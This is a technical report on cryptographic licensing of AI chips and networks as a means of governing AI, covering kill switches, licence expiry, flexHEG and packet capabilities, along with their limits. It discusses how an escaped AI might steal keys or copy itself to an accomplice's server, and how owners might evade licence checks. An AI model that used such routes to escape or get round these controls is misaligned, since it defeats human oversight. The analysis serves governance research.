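# Cryptographic authorisation of computation and communication as a means of governing AI, and its limits

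## What is cryptographic authorisation, and how would it apply to AI?

Cryptographic authorisation makes a machine carry out an operation only if it receives a permission that it can verify mathematically. The party that issues permissions, the authoriser, holds a secret number, and nobody without that number can produce a valid permission. Most phones already do this for operating-system updates, installing only those the manufacturer has approved. Since 2022 several researchers have proposed that the specialised chips that train and run AI models should stop, or slow drastically, unless they keep receiving new permissions from a company, a regulator or a group of governments. Similar checks could be added to networks and to the software tools that AI systems use. The cryptography is old and in daily use, but most of the chips that would enforce these permissions exist only as designs.

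### Keys, signatures and one small example

Suppose a machine in a data centre needs a regulator's permission before it can train an AI model. The regulator holds a pair of mathematically related large numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Combining the private key with a message produces a digital signature, a value that fits only that message. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues for federal agencies, states the property on which the scheme depends: anyone can verify a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

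1. The machine generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the regulator with its own serial number and a description of the job, say 1,000 hours of computing.
2. The regulator decides whether to allow the job. If it does, it signs the whole request and sends it back.
3. The machine checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which the manufacturer built into the circuit. It also checks that the nonce and serial number are its own.
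4. If everything matches, the machine runs for 1,000 hours. Otherwise it stays idle.

Each element blocks a particular way of cheating. If the owner changes 1,000 hours to 100,000, the signature no longer matches the message. A copy of the permission fails on a second machine because the serial number is wrong. Reusing the permission next month fails because the machine has since generated a new nonce. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), a design for locks inside AI chips, proposes 128-bit nonces. Even after 36 trillion licences (signed permissions of this kind), the chance that a new nonce matches an old one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

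A built-in public key works well as long as there is one regulator with one key. If the regulator wants regional offices to sign permissions as well, it needs certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain party, usually for a limited period. The machine stores only the root key, which is the public key at the top of the hierarchy. It checks the root's signature on the office's certificate, then the office's signature on the permission. But whoever holds the private half of the root key can create new authorisers at will.

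Signatures are also fairly slow. *Don't Trust the Cloud, Verify* (2015) reports that an ordinary computer took about 5 milliseconds to sign a message with RSA, a common signature algorithm, and about 220 microseconds to check one. A message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that sender and checker compute with the same secret key, took under 20 microseconds. *SecureTime* (2017) gives the usual rule of thumb that signatures are a hundred to a thousand times slower than MACs, though it also investigates newer signature schemes that might narrow the gap. The delay doesn't matter for a job that lasts 1,000 hours, but it matters a great deal for a router, because at 220 microseconds per message a single processor could check only about 4,500 messages a second. The drawback of a MAC is that the checker must hold the secret key, so anyone who extracts the key from the checking device can forge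 permissions for it. A chip that checks signatures can store only a public key, which can't be used to forge permissions.

Two weaknesses lie outside the exchange itself. The first is that future quantum computers are likely to break the signature algorithms now in widest use, as NIST warns in a 2025 draft of its guidance on managing keys. Replacements are on the way, but the change is a problem for a chip with a public key permanently wired into it. The second is theft of the regulator's key, because a machine cannot distinguish a permission signed by the regulator from one signed by a thief with the same key. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* compares a key to the combination of a safe, since even the strongest safe gives no protection against someone who knows the combination.

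### Who someone is and what they may do

Authentication establishes who a party is, and authorisation determines what that party may do. NIST's draft illustrates the difference with a guard who hands over the key to a locked room only after examining a visitor's credentials and confirming both the visitor's identity and their right to enter. An AI company could prove its identity and still not be authorised to run a particular training job.

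Identification and authorisation are easy to confuse with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps by using software tools and other agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a website or service dealing with an agent should be able to verify that the agent is an AI, which person it acts for, and whether it has permission for the specific action. Only the last of these checks is authorisation. A scheme that only gave every agent an identity would help investigators after a harmful act, but it would not block the act.

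### A permission that runs out

Petrie proposes a chip that halts unless it keeps receiving authorisation. An owner could evade a remote "off" command by unplugging the network cable, and Petrie argues that no such signal can reliably reach chips that are offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place. The design is a dead man's switch, named after the handle that a train driver must keep holding for the train to move. The chip has a usage allowance of zero whenever it powers on. A valid licence adds to the allowance, each authorised operation subtracts one, and the chip halts at zero. To stop the chip, the authoriser issues no more licences.

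A chip that receives no message keeps running under a stop command but shuts down under a dead man's switch. The dead man's switch is therefore harder to evade, but it makes accidents worse, because a hospital that loses its connection to the authoriser loses the use of its chips just as a smuggler would. To reduce this risk, Petrie proposes making licences last for days and planning backup channels, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices.

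But longer licences bring back some of the original problem. If the authoriser issues a seven-day licence on Monday morning and learns of a danger at noon, the machine can keep running for nearly a week. A one-hour licence would stop the machine sooner, but it would also turn every two-hour network failure into a shutdown. How long a licence should last depends on which of these errors would do more harm, and the answer may well differ between a hospital and a laboratory training an experimental model.

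### From "crypto-fed computation" to the "crypto drip"

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, proposed the idea in a June 2022 blog post, *Crypto-fed Computation*. Under this proposal, high-powered AI chips would need "a steady stream of cryptographic keys" to keep working, and without it they would slow to a small fraction of their speed or stop. Aguirre wanted this partly for monitoring, since whoever supplies the keys knows how many go where. It would also make large computing projects depend on the continuing consent of an outside regulator. And because the chips would be idle by default, an AI system that escaped its operators' control would soon run out of keys unless it also took over their source.

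The post sketches several ways to deliver the keys, from blockchain tokens to single-use codes. Aguirre disclaimed expertise in such designs, called the plan "embryonic" and asked readers to look for fatal flaws. Most of the obstacles Aguirre listed were commercial. The chips would probably cost more, buyers would have little reason to want hardware that outsiders can monitor, and anyone with bad intentions could use chips without the lock.

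Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, adopted the idea, crediting Aguirre, as a small part of a larger plan in which powerful hardware would run only software that carried a mathematical proof of its own safety. They called the stream of keys a "crypto drip" and suggested a tiered supply, in which a regulator would issue tokens to an approved project and the project would distribute them among its machines. Tokens could expire shortly after issue, so that the issuer could shut down every dependent AI system by halting the supply. Expiry would also help prevent chips from stockpiling surplus keys, a problem Aguirre had noticed. Tegmark and Omohundro also proposed "mortal AI", a program with an expiry date after which hardware with a trustworthy clock would not run it.

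The paper compared the kill switch to engineering a laboratory bacterium to need a rare chemical, so that it dies if it escapes. The analogy is good, but the bacterium's dependence is a safeguard only because the chemical is absent outside the laboratory. An escaped AI system that found unlocked chips or stole a signing key would have what it needed to keep running. The paper gave each of these ideas a few sentences in an appendix of research problems and did not specify a circuit or a protocol for any of them.

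More detailed work followed, including Petrie's, but in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues still described research on licensing AI chips as nascent. The closest commercial example they found was Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences that unlock certain functions of a chip. Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can sell chips with locked functions, but it is much weaker evidence that the lock would withstand an owner with a billion dollars and a strong reason to break it.

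### Where a check could sit

The enforcement point, where a machine checks the permission, determines what the check can take into account. Suppose a company's AI agent pays a supplier's invoice. The agent's model runs on a processor, the payment order crosses a network, and the bank's software carries it out. A check could take place at any of these points.

A meter on the processor can count arithmetic operations, memory transfers, traffic between chips, energy or clock cycles, all of which O'Gara and colleagues list as possible bases for a licence. These counts show how much work a chip is doing and give some clue to the type of work, because large-scale training moves a great deal of data between chips. They do not show what the work is for, so the meter would give much the same reading whether or not the agent was paying a fraudster.

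A check on the network covers packets, the small units in which data travels. *FABRID* (2023) describes EPIC, a protocol that works on SCION, an alternative design for routing internet traffic. For every packet, the sender computes a separate MAC for each network on the route and includes a timestamp unique to that packet. Routers at each network's border check the MAC meant for them. EPIC is not specific to AI, but it shows how a router could verify where a packet came from, when it was sent, and whether the sender may use that route. If the company encrypts its traffic, as nearly all companies do, the router cannot read the invoice.

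The last place to apply authorisation is the individual action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes arrangements in which a custodian holds the password or key for a service and the agent never does. The custodian compares the agent's request with what the user has permitted and performs the matching operation itself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already takes a related approach to payments. As *Provable Authority* (2026) explains, the user's permission is a signed mandate containing a hash of the transaction, a short digest that changes if any detail of the transaction changes. Such a check can distinguish a payment to the supplier from one to the fraudster, but it covers only the requests that pass through it. An agent with another route to the company's money would avoid it.

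### Two claims

Supporters of these schemes tend to claim both that nothing would run or communicate without permission and that this would make AI governable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes both claims in its case for offline licensing, in which a chip checks its licence locally and stops when the licence runs out. It calls the result a "controllable pause button" with which governments could halt AI development that needs a lot of computing, even after the chips are in use. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious, using "governable" to mean that it should be possible to control access to large-scale AI computing under shared rules.

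Whether chip locks could prevent all unauthorised computation depends mainly on engineering and coverage. They would fail if enough capable chips lacked them, if owners could remove them, or if someone stole the keys. Governing AI also depends on which requests authorisers approve. Even if every chip had a perfect lock, an authoriser who signed every request would govern nothing. Petrie expressly leaves open how authorisers should decide.

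The amount of computation, which a chip can measure, is also an imperfect guide to danger. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that computing hardware is the right thing to control because it is scarce, expensive and easy to count, while software spreads freely. But Aguirre concedes that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. The chapter cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems followed the same trend, then after five years a developer would need only about a hundredth of the computation to match today's performance, and a fixed limit would restrain very little.

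Governing AI might not require a lock on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues would aim hardware controls at the few frontier developers, who may use more than 100,000 advanced chips to train a system. A regulator could control training on that scale even if many other chips were unlocked, but it could not then control the use of a small model that has already been trained and can run on a single machine.

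## How would a processor refuse to run without a signed licence?

A processor that refuses to run without a signed licence needs a circuit that can check licences and stop the rest of the chip. The published designs differ mainly in where the check happens. The simplest designs reuse parts that AI chips already have. The most ambitious would seal each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that inspects everything going in or out.

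### Tokens, messages and single-use keys

Aguirre wanted a lock that an owner could bypass only by, in effect, remanufacturing the chip. *Crypto-fed Computation* sketches three ways to supply the permissions, and Aguirre pointed out a weakness in each.

In the first scheme, a group of processor cores has its own cryptocurrency wallet. To do a certain number of calculations, the cores must "burn" some tokens by sending them to an address from which nobody can recover them. Once the wallet is empty, computation stops until the regulator deposits more. Because a blockchain is a public record, an inspector who doesn't control the supply of tokens could still see how many each wallet was burning. However, the chip must be able to verify that the burn happened. Aguirre was unsure how to prevent an owner from intercepting the transaction and sending the chip a fake confirmation, which would let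 the owner run computations without burning tokens.

The second scheme replaces the blockchain with signed messages between each core and a separate hardware controller. Each has a private key that exists nowhere else, and they exchange public keys when the owner first sets them up. The core requests permission to run a number of further calculations, and the controller either sends it or doesn't. One controller could probably serve many cores. The cryptography is standard, but each core needs its own communication software, and Aguirre worried that this software would have to be provably secure against tampering.

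The third scheme relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a short value from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. The manufacturer chooses a string of text and a set of keys, which are random numbers. It hashes each key together with the text, then builds the text and the hashes, but not the keys, into the chip. When the regulator releases a key, the chip hashes it with the text and checks the result against the stored hashes. A match unlocks a set number of calculations, and the chip permanently erases the matching hash so that the key can't work twice.

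This is the easiest of the three to build directly into a circuit, but it fixes the chip's lifetime supply of computation at the factory. A chip that used one key a day for five years would need 1,825 hashes, or about 58 kilobytes with SHA-256, the hash function Aguirre suggested. After those five years, it would be permanently unusable. The chip would also need a separate channel for requesting keys.

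Aguirre suggested combining all three. The chip would burn tokens and send the controller a hash of the transaction. The controller would check the blockchain before sending single-use keys in a signed message, so the chip would not have to confirm the burn itself. Aguirre thought the combination fairly strong, though complex.

### A licence check in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, looked for the simplest version of offline licensing that could work on chips already in use. The chip's firmware, low-level software that the manufacturer can update after sale, would check for a licence. The immediate purpose was to support the export controls the United States introduced in October 2022. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licences ran out.

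The regulator signs each licence, a small file that specifies one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under seven days.

When the chip starts, it checks its memory for a licence. The licence must name that chip, carry a higher number than any licence the chip has used before, and have a valid signature from the regulator. If the licence passes these checks, the chip records the number as used, adds the licence's allowance to its meter, and runs normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no further work.

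Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to running time. Many chips also have several clocks, and a mismatch between them could expose tampering. A finer measure would add little, since the design is only meant to switch chips on or off.

The scheme needs three features in the chip:

- **Firmware verification**, so that the chip loads only firmware signed by its manufacturer. Otherwise the owner could install a version without the licence check.
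- **Rollback protection**, which blocks old versions of the firmware. The manufacturer signed those too, before the licence check existed.
- **Secure non-volatile memory**, which keeps its contents when the power is off and which the owner cannot rewrite. It holds the chip's identity and the number of the last licence used. If the owner could restore an earlier state of this memory, one licence would last for ever.

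Petrie inferred from Nvidia's published description of the H100, a data-centre AI chip, that it already had all three. It was unclear how much secure memory the chip had to spare. Chips often keep such records in microscopic fuses, which they can blow but never restore, and Petrie guessed that only tens or hundreds of bits might be free. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept only 100 licences. For the chip to last five years, each licence would have to run for about 18 days, which is a long time to wait for a licence to expire in an emergency.

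A chip without enough secure memory could instead send a new request containing a nonce each time it needed permission. It would need no record of old licences, but the owner could no longer load licences in advance. Numbered licences do allow this, so an owner could stockpile them in case the regulator stops issuing more. Petrie proposes that the regulator grant new licences only after receiving an attestation, a signed statement from the chip that it has used its earlier ones. Honest owners also lose whatever remains of the current licence when they switch the chip off.

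Because the check is in one place, an attacker only has to defeat that check, and disturbing the power supply at the right moment can sometimes make a chip accept false firmware. Petrie offered the design as a stopgap until manufacturers could build stronger protection into the chip itself.

### Ten thousand locks on one chip

The stronger version is the embedded off-switch that Petrie published in 2025. It replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block does a simple job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. If even a few blocks stop, the chip's results are wrong, so an attacker would have to defeat blocks all over the chip without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them.

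A single block would work like this:

1. When the power comes on, the block generates a 128-bit nonce using a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose timing varies unpredictably.
2. A small controller elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and passes them out, usually through the chip's owner, to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back by the same route. The controller and the owner could delay or discard a licence, but they couldn't forge one.
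4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer wired permanently into the circuit. It also checks that the licence matches its own nonce.
5. If both checks succeed, the block adds the licensed amount to its usage allowance, which starts at zero and falls by one each time the block does its adding or routing.
6. When the allowance runs out, the block stops, and the chip is useless until a new licence arrives.

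The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a block. A compact circuit for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator needs about 70 more transistors, and Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so one block would use one two-millionth of them. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5%.

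So the silicon would be cheap, and most of the difficulty is in designing and operating the system. Engineers would have to fit thousands of extra circuits into a layout where timing is already tight, and a faulty block could stop a customer's chip. The chip must also send out its nonces. Petrie estimates these at about 10 kilobytes, which is consistent with several hundred blocks per chip; 10,000 blocks with 16 bytes each would produce 160 kilobytes. Even that is very little data, but a data centre that keeps its machines off all outside networks may object to exporting any. Because every block needs its own licence, a million chips could require billions of signatures a day.

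### Blocks with different kinds of lock

Petrie also sketched blocks that leave out particular parts of the main design. One such part is the random number generator, which is hard to inspect because a subtly biased one still looks random. A block could instead combine its own identity number with a counter that goes up after every licence. The counter would use antifuses, which are memory cells that can be written only once, and 2,000 of them would be enough for daily licences over five years.

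Another variant drops public-key cryptography, which a future quantum computer might break. The block and the authoriser share a 256-bit secret key, which the authoriser uses with the AES-256 cipher to prove that a licence is genuine. As with a MAC, each block then contains a secret that somebody might extract. Petrie would give every block a different key, so that an attacker who scanned one block could not use its key against another. The authoriser would then have to manage thousands of keys for every chip.

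The last variant uses no cryptography. At the factory, the manufacturer writes 10,000 secret bits into the block and gives the authoriser a copy. The nonce selects 50 positions, and a valid licence consists of the 50 bits at those positions. Each licence reveals up to 50 of the secret bits, so Petrie would make these licences monthly and allows for about 100 of them over five years. By the end, the owner would have seen at most 5,000 bits, half of the total, and would typically know 25 of the 50 bits in a new request. Finding the other 25 could take 2²⁵ guesses (about 34 million), or roughly a year with a one-second delay after each guess.

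The estimate of a year is probably too high, because it assumes a typical request. An owner who could keep asking for new nonces would wait for an easy one. At one request per second, a nonce with 12 or fewer unknown bits would turn up in about two hours on average. Twelve bits have only 4,096 possible values, so guessing would take little more than another hour. A strict limit on new requests, or longer licences drawn from a larger secret, would make the attack much harder.

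Petrie would mix several kinds of block on one chip because they have different weaknesses. A quantum computer that could forge ECDSA signatures would not unlock the blocks that use AES. A laboratory that could read secrets out of silicon might unlock the AES blocks but would learn nothing useful from an ECDSA block's public key. The chip stays locked as long as one kind of block remains secure and controls something essential. But honest owners would also need valid licences for every kind. If the authoriser lost its copy of the secret bits, a chip could stop even though all its signatures were valid.

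### A second processor between the chip and the world

A security block only counts, and cannot detect which model the chip is running or which other chips it is working with. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is meant to enforce more detailed rules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed enclosing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second, general-purpose processor. All data and instructions would pass through this guarantee processor, which could block or encrypt them. If someone broke into the case, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip.

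The rules would be software, so they could change as AI changed. A regulator might limit the total computation in a training run, or require a licence only for jobs above a certain size. The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if an agreed number of parties, possibly including several governments, had signed them.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how licences could also keep a chip's rules up to date. Each licence would name the oldest version of the rules that the authoriser still accepts, and a chip with an older version would stop until its owner installed the update. Licences could arrive by any route, including a one-way link that lets data in but not out. An owner could ignore a new rule until the current licence expired, so three-month licences would allow a delay of up to three months.

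They suggest that the best place for the guarantee processor may be the network interface controller, the component that connects a chip to the rest of a data centre. Other companies can make this part, so a designer might add flexHEG without redesigning the AI chip. It also handles data moving between machines, which matters because large training runs spread work over thousands of chips.

Simply adding up the chips' totals in such a run can count the same operations more than once. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back. B reports a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip whose work could have affected its data, and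 replace a chip's count whenever a higher one arrives. Even with a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

A developer might still cheat by training a model up to the limit, exporting it, and bringing it back as though it were fresh data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could demand an auditor's certificate for large amounts of incoming data, or delay the data's entry. Petrie and Aarne consider a limit of 10²⁶ operations with a three-month delay. Reaching 10²⁷ operations by repeated restarts would then take about 30 months. The delay might also be a burden for honest developers if auditors were slow.

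Routing everything through one component has drawbacks. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%, unless dedicated circuits did the work. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and adds that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure and that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through it would reduce performance.

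Ansari compares flexHEG with the embedded off-switch and a third, cheaper option. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic between chips, and a manufacturer could add a limit set by a licence. But engineers designed these counters to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari judges this option the weakest against a hostile owner. It might suffice for domestic rules with cooperative cloud companies, but an international agreement would need something closer to flexHEG.

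### What a licence can be tied to

The simplest licence allows a quantity of work, which the chip measures in clock cycles or operations. A licence can instead cover a period of time, but if the chip measures time by counting cycles, an owner can leave it idle for months and save the allowance for later. A real-time clock prevents this, provided the owner can't stop it or set it back.

Licences might also allow computation only with specific model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Petrie mentions this as future work for the embedded off-switch. The 2025 design does not specify how a block would recognise the weights, and it is hard to see how a circuit that adds numbers or routes packets could do so alone. Petrie and colleagues suggest a more plausible method for flexHEG, which is to encrypt a model's weights as they leave one device so that only certain other flexHEG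 devices can use them. Either approach suits a finished model better than one in training, because training keeps changing the weights.

A licence reveals little about what the owner is using the chip for, whichever of these it specifies. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, and the operation count depends on the size of the grids, not on what the numbers mean. A standard language model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 140 billion operations for each token, or word fragment, it produces. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 140 trillion operations, whether it is a bread recipe or instructions for making a nerve agent.

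Other measurements give better clues to the type of work. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption, network traffic and memory use. Those results came from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against owners who disguise their work. Large training runs are also hard to recognise from a single machine because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, each chip on its own may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

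One proposal would have the developer declare each operation, so that the guarantee processor could recompute a random sample and check that the chip did what the developer claimed. *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* (Ganji, 2025) described a more cryptographic approach from a team working on flexHEG. The AI chip would give the guarantee processor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true, such as that the chip is only classifying images, without revealing the data behind it. The team did not yet have a demonstration in May 2025. Even a perfect proof would not reveal what the chip was being used for, because it would by design conceal the images, which could show pets or people whom a government wanted to arrest.

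*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) objects that licensing schemes assume the danger comes from people who should not have the chip. A licensed chip at an honest company would keep running a model that had begun to act against the company's wishes. The authoriser could refuse the next licence, but only if someone noticed the problem and reported it.

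### Cost and time

Petrie thought in 2024 that a firm could produce a firmware proof of concept in about three months and a more robust version in six. In the best case, chips could have had the check within a year, with a hardware version following in two to four years. In April 2026, Ansari still classed both hardware off-switches and on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie's technical estimate may still have been right, because only the manufacturer can sign new firmware, so an outside researcher can't deploy the design however quickly it is programmed.

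Petrie and Aarne propose a research effort on flexHEG costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for flexHEG's separate parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work to combine them. If the parts fitted easily into existing machines, deployment might take two to four years. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for AI companies' planned data centres.

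Building flexHEG into the AI chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if a manufacturer started in December 2026, older chips would stop being useful for this work between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. Those dates assume that computing capacity keeps growing as fast as it has. If growth slowed, older chips would stay useful for longer.

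Petrie and Aarne also guess that buyers would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations demanded it, and perhaps 20% with support from the highest levels. On transistor count alone, the embedded off-switch would fit comfortably within the lowest figure. It is harder to say whether flexHEG would too, because its enclosure must keep intruders out while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip.

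### What engineers have built

The flexHEG team started on a prototype in 2024, using off-the-shelf parts that cost under $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. By April 2025, one version took high-resolution measurements of a chip's power consumption, which is still far short of a processor that can inspect and block all of a chip's data.

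*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, includes circuit code for two designs of GPU, the type of processor on which most AI runs. An outside monitor sends a 64-byte message, and a circuit on the chip authenticates it with a stored secret key and then disables or slows the processor. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, and the circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. But this is a stop command, not an expiring licence, so an owner could keep the chip running by blocking the message.

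Aguirre suggested that a chip without permission might slow down instead of stopping, and Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. Ma and colleagues simulated slowdowns on a model of Nvidia's A100 chip and found that restricting parts of the memory system to an eighth of their normal capacity or speed could slow AI work by up to 80%. Shrinking a shared memory cache slowed the stage in which a language model reads a prompt but had almost no effect on the stage in which it writes the answer. Adding delay to the same cache slowed the writing stage and had almost no effect on the reading stage. The controls would need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit memory cells, and the slowdown settled within 80,000 clock cycles, a tiny fraction of a second. Ma and colleagues leave the secure delivery of the command to other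 work.

The closest thing to a working licence check came in November 2026 with *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026), which describes a gate built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The gate sits between an ordinary processor, which submits jobs, and an accelerator that multiplies matrices. For each job, a separate circuit board, the authoriser, writes out all 12 settings the accelerator needs, including where to find the data, how large the matrices are and when to start. It encrypts this list, attaches an unencrypted sequence number and adds an authentication tag that covers both. To make the tag, it uses a secret key it shares with the gate but not with the processor's ordinary software. The gate holds back the whole job until it has checked the tag and confirmed that the sequence number is higher than any it has already accepted. It then marks the number as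 used and sends the settings to the accelerator.

Checking the job as a whole is important. In a software model, El-Hadedy tested a gate that approved each setting separately by joining the first part of one approved job to the last part of another. In 8,000 of 11,000 attempts, the accelerator started a job that nobody had approved. When the gate checked the whole job instead, it blocked all of these mixtures.

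On the real hardware, El-Hadedy ran a small language model 100 times. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It added about 10 microseconds to each job, which in total came to between 0.5% and 1.4% of the accelerator's running time. El-Hadedy also proved mathematically that, for every possible sequence of inputs to the circuit code, the gate sends nothing to the accelerator unless its cipher circuit has reported a valid tag.

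These are good results for a check on individual jobs, but they depend on keeping hostile software from resetting or reconfiguring the FPGA, and the prototype does not itself prevent this. The gate also controls which addresses the accelerator reads from but does not check the data stored there, so anyone who could replace the numbers at an approved address could run a different model under a valid permission. El-Hadedy did not measure how long the authoriser took to seal and deliver each job, although a single pass through even this small model needed 210 jobs.

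## How would a network refuse traffic that carries no permission?

A chip licence limits how much a machine can compute but not where it sends the results. On today's internet, any machine can send packets to any other, and routers deliver them whether or not the receiver wants them. In a network that denied traffic by default, routers would drop every packet that lacked proof of permission. Engineers have been designing such networks since the early 2000s, mainly to stop attackers from flooding websites with traffic. The designs differ in who gives permission, which matters at least as much for governing AI as the cryptography does.

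### Permission from the receiver

In *Off by Default!* (2005), Ballani, Chawathe and colleagues objected that the internet's openness exposes every machine to attack by every other. They proposed that a router forward packets from machine A to machine B only if B has registered that it is willing to receive traffic from A. B could change its registered permissions at any time, so new kinds of application could still spread.

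SIFF and TVA give the receiver similar control without making routers store lists. In *SIFF*, by Yaar, Perrig and Song, a sender first transmits an "explorer" packet, and each router along the path adds a short mark computed from the packet's header and the router's place in the network. Together the marks form a capability, an unforgeable token that in this case lets its holder reach one destination. If the receiver wants the traffic, it returns the capability, and the sender copies it into later packets. Each router recalculates its own mark and drops any packet in which that mark is wrong. The routers change their marks from time to time, and the new marks reach only the receiver. To end a connection, the receiver stops passing them on to the sender.

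In *TVA*, Yang, Wetherall and Anderson found several weaknesses in SIFF. Each router's mark was only two bits long, so an attacker might guess a whole set. A receiver that approved the wrong sender also could not limit how much that sender transmitted before the permission expired. In TVA, each router issues a 64-bit value containing an 8-bit timestamp and a 56-bit hash of the sender's and receiver's addresses, the router's incoming and outgoing connections, the time and a secret. The receiver hashes this value again with limits on data and time, and the resulting capability is valid only within those limits.

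A sender has no capability when it makes its first request, so TVA lets requests through without a capability but limits them to 5% of each link's capacity. A public website would have to grant nearly every request at first, then cut off senders that misbehaved.

Both systems still carry traffic that lacks permission, but at the lowest priority, so that older computers keep working. During a flood, routers forward packets that have a capability ahead of those that don't. When a link is half empty, somebody could send a stolen AI model over it at nearly full speed without a capability. Routers could drop packets that lack one, but that would cut off every computer that had not been upgraded.

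Even without this gap, requiring the receiver's permission does not restrain two parties who want to communicate. *NetFence* (2010) points out that when a sender and a receiver collude to flood a link, earlier capability systems can at best give each machine's packets a separate queue. If an AI system were copying itself to an accomplice's server, the server would grant it a capability immediately.

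### Permission from a third party

In SANE and Ethane, two Stanford designs for company networks, a central controller decides which traffic to allow. In SANE, the controller issues the sender an encrypted route to attach to its packets. In Ethane, a switch passes the first packet of each new connection to the controller, which checks it against the company's policy. If the policy allows the connection, the controller instructs the switches along a path to carry it. *What's (Not) Validating Network Paths* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) classes Ethane among systems that enforce a path but do not verify afterwards that packets took it.

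A central controller suits a rule such as "this cluster may send data to these four addresses", because the computers at either end of a connection cannot override it. But one organisation has to run all the switches, and the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks.

In SCION, the alternative routing design introduced earlier, each network approves certain routes across its own equipment and issues a cryptographic tag for each one. A sender chooses from the approved routes and puts their tags in its packets for border routers to check. Networks use this power to enforce their business arrangements, for example by refusing routes that would cost them money. A government could in principle order networks to approve routes for AI data centres only under certain conditions, but none of these designs includes a role for government.

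### Thirty nanoseconds per packet

A link that carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second moves about 33 million 1,500-byte packets in that time, or one every 30 nanoseconds. Smaller packets leave less time for each one. *Network Traffic Hashing*, a set of notes by the engineering firm Amodo Design on recording data-centre traffic, calculates that the same link could carry 595 million minimum-size packets a second, or one every 1.7 nanoseconds.

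A router can check many packets at once, so a single check can take longer than 30 nanoseconds if the router has enough processors. Signatures would need a great many processors, because the public-key operations they use take several microseconds each, according to *EPIC* (Legner, Klenze and colleagues, 2020). SCION's MAC checks can take as little as 10 nanoseconds, according to an article also titled *EPIC* (2020) from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. The table shows roughly how many processor cores each method would occupy on the 400-gigabit link.

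| Check on each packet | Time | Cores needed |
|---|---|---|
| RSA signature, as measured in *Don't Trust the Cloud, Verify* | 220 microseconds | 7,300 |
| Public-key operation, taking "several microseconds" from Legner and colleagues as 5 | 5 microseconds | 170 |
| All of an EPIC router's work, in software | about 450 nanoseconds | 15 |
| One SCION MAC check, at its fastest | 10 nanoseconds | a third of one |

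Signing every packet would also slow the sender. At 5 milliseconds per RSA signature, one processor could sign only 200 packets a second, or about a third of a megabyte.

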